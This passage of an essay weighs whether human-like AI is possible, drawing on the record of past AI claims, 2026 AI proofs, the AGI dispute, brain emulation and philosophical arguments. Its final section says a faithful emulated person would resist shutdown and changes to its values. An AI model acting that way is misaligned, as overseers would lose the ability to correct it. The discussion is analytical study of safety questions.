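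With the 95% figure, the next claim by similar people with similar methods has only about a 2% chance of being true (0.37 × 0.05). Someone can therefore be nearly certain that the next announcement is false and still think there is a better than one-in-three chance that human-like AI is possible.

### Which past cases to count

Both calculations assume that the ten claims are comparable with the eleventh. In practice someone has to choose the reference class, and that choice can determine the result. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company announces that its language model can pass for a person in a new kind of conversation. If the reference class is the ten failed claims, the new claim has an 8% chance of holding up. If it is four recent claims about how language models behave, three of which held up, the chance is (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 67%.

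The cases also have to be independent. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the forecasts in a collection of 65 published forecasts of human-level AI came from three sources. Five were by the earliest AI scientists, 18 by a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and 23 by people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. Members of a group tend to share their mistakes. Many early researchers believed that a program that mastered chess would have reached the core of human thought, and forecasts that rest on that belief amount to little more than one failed forecast. If the ten failures above came from only three mistakes, the probability of impossibility would be 54%, not 63%, and the next claim would have a one-in-five chance.

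Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, argued from this record in an October 2025 lecture. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026), he said he had heard for a quarter of a century that the problems would be solved next year with a little more data. The promises he cites are about timing and were made by people with products to sell. Their failure is a good reason to doubt the next such date, but much weaker evidence about what the products will eventually do.

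A sensible way to choose a reference class is to ask why the old claims failed and whether the same cause still applies. If ELIZA's users were fooled because they supplied the meaning themselves, ELIZA belongs in the reference class for any claim that rests on users' impressions, but not for a claim that a program passed a test its users cannot influence. Claims about human-like motives have almost no reference class because so few people have made them. With no cases to count, Laplace's rule gives a probability of one half, which is just its starting assumption.

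### The sceptics' record

Sceptics have made failed claims too. Dreyfus was wrong about chess, and Bar-Hillel was wrong about fully automatic translation. So was the librarian Mortimer Taube, who argued in 1961 that translation needs an intuition that computers cannot have. Muehlhauser found almost no argument for this in Taube's book beyond a misuse of Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems. By Laplace's rule, after three failures out of three, the next claim that computers will never do something would have a one-in-five chance of being right.

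Sceptics' claims held up much better when they were limited to existing methods and the near future. In 1966 a committee advising the American government correctly reported that no machine had translated general scientific text and that none was likely to soon. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said in 1961 that recognizing patterns and translating languages might take a new type of computer in which no single component had an easily described job, a fair description of a neural network. Muehlhauser also defends much of Dreyfus's 1965 critique. When Dreyfus wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer", he often meant one programmed with the techniques of the day, and he was largely correct about those techniques.

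Muehlhauser guesses that 40 hours of study in the 1960s would have led him to Shannon's view. Shannon had almost no record of failed claims to draw on. He reached his view by looking at what the programs did and how they did it, which is still a better guide than counting failed claims.

Cautious predictions about timing can also be wrong. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Forecasters with strong track records gave a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another of the Millennium problems, which each carry a $1 million prize, before the end of the year. One surprise does not discredit a 10% forecast, since events given a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten, but nobody who relied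 on past difficulty would have expected it.

### What AI proved in 2026

The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread out. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had produced with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) counts it among hundreds of long-standing problems that mathematicians and AI had solved since September.

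Six months earlier, an OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat sheet can be exactly one unit apart, and thought a slightly skewed square grid was close to the best arrangement. The model found a better one using tools from number theory that few people would have thought to apply. In The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*, the mathematician Thomas Bloom says that to find it, a person would have had to know those tools, spend serious time on the problem and bet that Erdős was wrong. He credits the AI with "superhuman levels of patience" and vast technical knowledge.

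These are human-level results by any standard, and beyond what any person had managed. They leave open whether the machines are human-like, and they are not evidence about the systems' goals. Claude's explanation of the Riemann proof in ordinary language runs to more than 250,000 pages, while a rival draft written without AI, which mathematicians are still checking, has 900. In The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (2026), the mathematician Eugenia Cheng compares the achievement to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest and calling it mountaineering. Yet the ideas may be more familiar than the length suggests. Researchers who studied OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis found many ideas that people had already toyed with. Kevin Buzzard, who helped to verify the November proof, says that mathematicians know it is correct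 but do not yet know what it is.

### The dispute over human-level intelligence

In a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues had already answered yes. According to Erika Johnson, who described the comment for their university, they sorted the evidence into three tiers, from lowest to highest: passing the Turing test, expert work such as winning olympiad medals, and revolutionary discovery. They claimed only the lower two for language models. In mathematics, at least, the Riemann proof is now strong evidence for the third.

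They also say that intelligence does not have to follow the human model, so a reader can accept their whole argument and still think language models are alien. One of them, Leon Bergen, says the models learned about the world through processes unlike human learning. Their claim therefore does not support anyone who needs a machine to be human-like in its thinking or motives.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that such claims confuse benchmark scores with real-world flexibility. François Chollet had made a related argument in 2019, summarized in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), that benchmarks measure skill and that developers can produce skill with enough training data. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects to the question itself, because human-level intelligence is a mix of abilities and a machine can have some without others.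 None of these replies depends on the record of past claims.

According to ZDNet Korea's *튜링테스트는 통과했지만…AI가 사람처럼 생각할 필요가 있을까*, Chen and colleagues turn the argument from the record against their critics, complaining that sceptics retreat after every success and predict failure at the next stage. The complaint is fair against critics who never say what would change their minds. But Marcus and Miles Brundage agreed on ten difficult tasks and counted success at any eight as strong evidence of general intelligence.

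The same dispute returned in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The company's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. Huang had made the same claim earlier in the year, using a modest definition of AGI as an AI that creates a briefly successful app worth a billion dollars. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man's September statement came with a definition, a test or a threshold. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales offered to eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot.

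### What a claimant should have to show

The best way to overcome a bad record is to pass a test that a machine would almost certainly fail if the claim about it were false. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new claim starts with the 1-in-12 chance from Laplace's rule, and that a machine would pass the test 90% of the time if the claim were true. If 30% of machines for which the claim is false would also pass, a pass raises the chance that the claim is true from 8% to only 21%. If just 1% of them would pass, the chance rises to 89%. Jones and Bergen's use of ELIZA and Ullman's altered stories both help to estimate how often machines pass when the claim is false, which matters far more than the score.

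In mathematics, a good test can quickly overturn a record of failed claims. Many people had claimed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Gizmodo's *Mathematicians Skeptical of Supposed Million-Dollar Proof* describes the five-page attempt in 2018 by Michael Atiyah, one of the greatest mathematicians of his time, which soon drew serious objections. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic admitted that he had not mastered the mathematics around his own proof, yet two independent organizations certified it within a day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that they ran several separate checking programs, two of which come with proofs that they cannot accept a false result. They also worked on an inert copy so that nothing hidden in the original files could interfere, and nobody had to trust Alpöge, Anthropic or Claude to accept the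 result.

Claims about human-like machines rarely come with anything so decisive, but claimants could do more than Brockman and Huang did. They should say in what respect the machine resembles people and, before the test, what result would count as failure. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asks which humans OpenAI means by "smarter than humans," at what tasks, and with what tools. The claim should also be about one system. In September OpenAI announced a proof of another Millennium problem, but AGI Society notes that a stronger internal model had produced it, so it was not evidence about Astra. Claimants should also report results with and without extra help. On a test of learning unfamiliar games, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. Finally, claimants should explain why the obstacles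 that defeated earlier machines do not defeat theirs.

Claims about motives are the hardest to check. A developer who says that an AI cares about people could publish predictions of what it will do when caring requires it to give something up, then let outsiders choose the situations and examine the network's internal activity. The outsiders would also need a second model, trained only to act as if it cared, to test whether their methods can tell the two models apart.

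## Whether human-like AI is possible in principle

A test can show that a particular machine is not human-like, but not that no machine ever could be. Some arguments about whether human-like AI is possible do not depend on the record of claims about existing machines. The main argument that it is possible starts from the fact that brains are physical. The arguments that it is impossible deny different kinds of likeness, so someone could accept one and reject the others.

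### The argument from physics

The argument has three steps:

1. A human brain is a physical system of finite size.
2. A computer could in principle model any finite physical system as closely as anyone likes.
3. So a computer could model a human brain, and the model would behave as the person would.

The second step is a version of a principle the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985. Ordinary computers could not meet his strict standard for quantum systems, so he described a quantum computer that could. The principle is a conjecture, and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose rejects what it implies about brains. He argues from Gödel's theorem that mathematicians can recognize truths that no program could prove, so brains must use physical processes that no ordinary computer can reproduce. Critics usually reply that his argument assumes human reasoning is consistent, which nobody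 has shown.

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, turned the argument into an engineering roadmap for scanning a brain in great detail, building a computer model of its parts and connections, and running it. The roadmap grew out of a meeting of experts in Oxford. According to Oxford Martin School's *Workshop* (2007), the problem was formidable but had a well-defined goal that seemed reachable by extrapolating from existing technology. Simon expected programmers to discover how thinking works, but an emulator would only need to copy the parts correctly. Herzog, Doerig and Sachse (2023), in *Why computational complexity may set impenetrable barriers for epistemic reductionism*, argue that complexity could, under certain conditions, stop anyone from explaining the mind in terms of its parts, even if the mind is entirely physical. A successful emulation might then be as hard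 to explain as the original brain.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses "simulation" for a model that only matches a system's outputs and "emulation" for one that reproduces their internal causes. It gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent one. An emulation of the writer would remember the event or report that it could not.

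### Where brain emulation stands

Researchers have mapped every connection in several adult fruit fly brains. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the worm *C. elegans*, the first animal mapped, to about $100 for young zebrafish. One group used a fly map to model the whole brain. As *Notable progress has been made in whole brain emulation* explains, the model's neurons are very simple. Each adds up incoming signals, which gradually leak away, and fires when the total is high enough. The model also has no body.

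The main obstacle to emulating a human brain is now a lack of data rather than computing power. Large clusters of chips have run models approaching the size of a human brain, though with simplified neurons and no map of a real human brain to copy. No one has recorded every neuron's signals in any animal's brain, and a wiring map does not show how strongly each connection acts. Researchers also don't know how much detail an emulation needs. Neurons and their connections might be enough, or the emulation might also have to include hormones, supporting cells and individual molecules.

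A fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons, a mouse 70 million and a person 86 billion. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and mapping a human brain $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would cut the cost of a human map to roughly $100 billion. That depends on automating the checking of the map. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and paying people to correct the map another $7–21 billion. Faithful emulations of brains with fewer than a million neurons may be possible within the decade, but a human emulation is much further off.

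### Searle's Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle argued that a program might behave exactly like a person and still not understand anything. He imagined himself locked in a room with an English rule book for manipulating Chinese characters. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to produce answers as good as a native speaker's, though he knows no Chinese. He argued that a computer running the same rules has nothing that he lacks, so it does not understand Chinese either.

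Searle gave the same answer to brain emulation. He imagined a man opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes arranged to copy the firing of a Chinese speaker's neurons. He thought that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese, just as a simulated storm leaves nobody wet. He thought brains produce understanding through their biology, and that a machine with the same causal powers could understand too.

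The strongest reply is that Searle is only one part of the room, and that the whole system might understand Chinese. He answered that he could memorize the rules, work entirely in his head, and still not know what the characters meant. His critics replied that his head would then contain two minds, and that the English-speaking one would not know what the other understood. The story also understates the scale of the process. If the program took a trillion steps to produce each word and Searle completed one step a second, a single word would take him about 32,000 years. Intuitions about a process on that scale are hard to trust. These points weaken Searle's reason for being sure that the system does not understand, though they don't prove that it does.

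Searle's argument concerns understanding and experience, so it matters less for alignment than it may seem. A paperclip-making AI that understood nothing in his sense could still use up all the iron. The argument would matter if safety required a machine that felt love, not just one that reliably acted as a loving being would.

### Dreyfus on bodies and ways of life

Dreyfus had criticized AI researchers for mistaking early successes for first steps. His deeper objection, in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), was that human understanding depends on skills that nobody can write down as a complete list of facts. Understanding a chair, for example, partly means knowing how to sit on one, which depends on having a body that bends and gets tired and on belonging to a society where people sit at tables. He therefore denied that a disembodied program could have human-like concepts or a human-like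 way of thinking.

Lenat, the founder of Cyc, answered with the case of Madeleine, a patient described by the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She was blind and could not use her hands for most of her life, but she had learned a great deal from books that people read to her. Dreyfus replied that she still had feelings and a body that people could move around in the world. Language models, which have no bodies, are a harder case for him. His defenders can say that the models get their everyday knowledge from writers who had bodies. They can also point to the puzzles that GPT-5 and Claude failed, in which an object was plainly visible to anyone in the room.

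Engineers could give a machine a body, or simulate one. Zanichelli and colleagues count this as part of brain emulation. Dreyfus later wrote that programmers would need to include a model of a body much like ours, with its needs, pleasures, pains and cultural background. That makes human-like understanding very difficult to build, but not impossible. If he was right, an engineer could not give an AI fully human concepts without also giving it human needs. This would be a problem for Carlsmith's plan, which relies on an AI sharing our concept of manipulation without having human drives.

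### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that no machine will ever have human-level general intelligence. They accept that the mind is entirely physical, but hold that computers can only run mathematical models and that no one can adequately model a *complex system*, meaning one that keeps evolving, depends on its context and never settles into a fixed range of states. They think human beings and their surroundings are such systems.

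The key concept is *ergodicity*. In an ergodic process, what happens to one case over a long time matches the average across many cases. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Suppose four players start with $100 each, and each gets a different one of the four possible results of two rounds. They finish with $225, $90, $90 and $36. The average has risen to $110.25, but three of the four have lost money. Over many more rounds, almost every player's wealth approaches zero, while the expected average keeps growing.

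Machine learning usually assumes that a system will face cases from the same distribution as its training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life does not meet this condition, so good performance in training guarantees nothing about future performance. They also respond to the argument from physics that a computer could in principle model a brain. Even if it could, they argue, someone would have to find the equations and the starting state of about 10²⁶ particles and their surroundings. An exact copy of one brain would also follow only one of the paths a human life could take, so it would not help predict an open world.

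The first answer concerns whether people can obtain a model, so it supports infeasibility better than impossibility. Proponents of emulation also hope to need far fewer than 10²⁶ numbers, because much of what single molecules do may not affect how a neuron behaves. The second answer sets too high a standard for an emulation, since each person also follows only one path. Landgrebe and Smith themselves define intelligence as responding well to new situations without preparation. People do this without an accurate model of the world's future, so a machine should not need one either. A child's early learning doesn't guarantee anything about the future, but most children grow up able to cope.

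Landgrebe and Smith also expect tests with properly withheld data to show that machines cannot handle sequences missing from their training. The proofs that AI systems found in 2026 were not in any training data. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that mathematics is a "logic system", which explicit rules can describe. But conversation is one of their main examples of a complex activity, and machines can now pass for people in conversations of up to 15 minutes.

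### A theorem about learning from people

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, present what they call a proof that nobody can feasibly build human-like AI by machine learning. They assume that human thought is a form of computation, so that a human-like program must exist. The difficulty is finding it.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, working under ideal conditions. Ingenia can draw as many error-free examples as time allows from a distribution *D*, which pairs situations with the things people do in them, and can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. The task, *AI-by-Learning*, is to find a program no larger than a fixed size *K* that behaves in a human-like way slightly more often than chance.

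Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours and people might show 10 of them in any given situation. A program that chose at random would be human-like 1% of the time. Ingenia has to beat 1% by some margin, which may shrink as situations become more complex, but not too quickly. For example, if a situation takes *n* = 100 binary digits to describe, a margin of 1/*n*² would make the target 1.01%. Ingenia's method may sometimes fail, as long as its chance of success does not shrink too quickly either.

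The proof relies on a puzzle called *Perfect-vs-Chance*. The solver gets strings of digits, each labelled yes or no, and a promise that either a small, fast program predicts every label or no program of that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that deciding which is true is intractable.

Suppose Ingenia had an efficient method for AI-by-Learning. Someone could give it the puzzle's strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, then test the resulting program on new strings. If the program beat chance, a good predictor would exist. If repeated attempts kept failing, a good predictor would almost certainly not exist. The method would therefore solve the puzzle efficiently, which nothing can do, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such method can exist.

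A problem is tractable if some method can solve it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of its size *n*, such as *n*³. An intractable problem may still be solvable, but even the best method may take something like 2ⁿ steps. At a billion steps a second, a problem of size 100 would take a thousandth of a second at *n*³ steps and about 40 trillion years at 2ⁿ. Results like Hirahara's also rest on assumptions that nearly all computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

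Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which may look human but will behave differently from people in a vast number of situations. Their theorem covers only systems that learn human-like behaviour from examples. A brain emulator would start from a scan of the brain instead, so the theorem would not rule out emulation.

### Guerzhoy's objection

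Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that *D* changes meaning during the argument. *D* is a distribution of human behaviour when van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem. In the proof, it can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, including the puzzle's strings and labels, which have nothing to do with people. The proof works only if Ingenia's method must learn from all such distributions. Guerzhoy quotes the appendix, which requires the method to work "regardless of the distribution".

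The theorem then shows that no efficient method can learn every pattern of this kind. Researchers have known something close to this since the 1980s, and this does not imply that human behaviour is one of the unlearnable patterns. Guerzhoy points out that replacing "human behaviour" with "labels for the photographs in ImageNet" would leave the mathematics unchanged, although networks have learned to label those photographs. The same proof would also rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

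Human behaviour is highly structured. People rarely utter random strings, and chess players nearly always make legal moves. A learning method can exploit such regularities, as image networks exploit correlations between nearby parts of a photograph. Guerzhoy thinks that repairing the proof requires defining human behaviour mathematically, then showing that it is hard to learn even for a method suited to it.

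One possible repair is to find a part of human behaviour that is provably unlearnable. For example, no machine can learn to predict the output of someone who encodes messages with a secret random key. But other people cannot predict it either, so a machine could fail at this and still be as human-like as anyone. A similar problem affects the theorem as a whole. Children learn to behave like the people around them from a modest number of examples. If they can do so because evolution gave them a head start, engineers might be able to give machines one too.

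The closest thing to a reply concerns the restriction on *D*. According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij considers it important that a computer could sample the distribution efficiently, as it could sample human behaviour if thinking is an efficient computation. Guerzhoy answers that this restriction still allows countless patterns that no human would produce. *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, by van Rooij and Guest, repeats the theorem without addressing the objection, and adds that the sun will die before machine learning produces human-level AI. As it stands, the objection succeeds, and the theorem does not show that learning human-like behaviour is intractable, although Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that it is tractable.

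*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) adds an argument from evolution. If producing creatures that use language were intractable, evolution would have solved an intractable problem, so either the standard assumptions about intractability are wrong or our existence is an extraordinarily unlikely accident. This counts against the broader claim that no feasible process can make a human-like mind, but it does not directly answer van Rooij and colleagues, because evolution had no examples of human behaviour to learn from.

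### Possible, feasible and worth building

Van Rooij and colleagues quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that "possible in principle bakes no bread". Showing that a human-like machine is possible in principle only rules out the claim that nobody could ever build one. Whether anyone can build one in practice depends on the method, the budget and which human traits the machine should have. Developers can already build programs that converse like people, but no known method produces a complete copy of a person's mind, and no known test would show that a machine feels anything.

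People who agree on all of that can still disagree about what to build. Zanichelli and colleagues report that some scientists want emulations in order to understand the brain, clinicians want to test treatments on them, and others hope AI with a brain-like design would be easier to align. They estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that building a mind would not be enough to explain it. Suleyman thinks developers could soon make AI that seems conscious but should choose not to.

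### Motives compared with cognition

Human motives may be easier to reproduce than human thinking. If Sarma and Hay or Byrnes are right about where motives come from, engineers might need to copy only a fairly small system, and the AI could learn the rest.

Yudkowsky argues, however, that training corrects bad reasoning more reliably than bad motives. Brain emulation has a further problem because many of the signals that set mood, hunger and attachment are chemicals that spread through brain tissue and do not appear on a wiring map. Zanichelli and colleagues note that these signals are especially hard to track on a large scale and that most current models leave them out. An early human emulation might therefore reason much as the original person did without caring about the same things.

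Language models acquire their apparent motives differently. If the persona theory is right, they learn them from characters in human text, along with the concepts. Human-like motives would then be easy to produce in some form. But the diary example suggests a limit, because a model can match everything a kind person wrote without having what made that person kind, and the difference might appear only in situations nobody wrote about.

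### Whether an emulated person would be safe

A faithful emulation of a person would have human motives without anyone having to define them. Its makers could emulate someone with a long record of honesty under pressure, which is better evidence of character than any laboratory test of a new AI. If human-like motives were enough for safety, such an emulation would be the safest AI anyone could build.

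But the emulation's circumstances would be unlike any person's. If it ran 1,000 times faster than a brain, it would live through a year in less than nine hours, and a conversation with an ordinary person would seem extremely slow. Its owners could also copy it. Sandberg and Bostrom, as quoted on the blog Overcoming Bias, wrote that the economic impact of copyable brains could be immense. A million copies of one person would share that person's blind spots, so they might all give way to the same temptation. People usually restrain one another partly because they differ, and a population of copies would lose much of that protection.

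A faithful emulation would also resist shutdown and changes to its values, as most people would. Its makers could remove that resistance, but the emulation would then be less faithful, and the original person's good record would be weaker evidence of how it would behave. They could instead run a single copy at normal speed and give it little power, much as Carlsmith would limit an AI with alien motives. Those limits would be harder to justify for an emulation, because it might be a person who had done nothing wrong.
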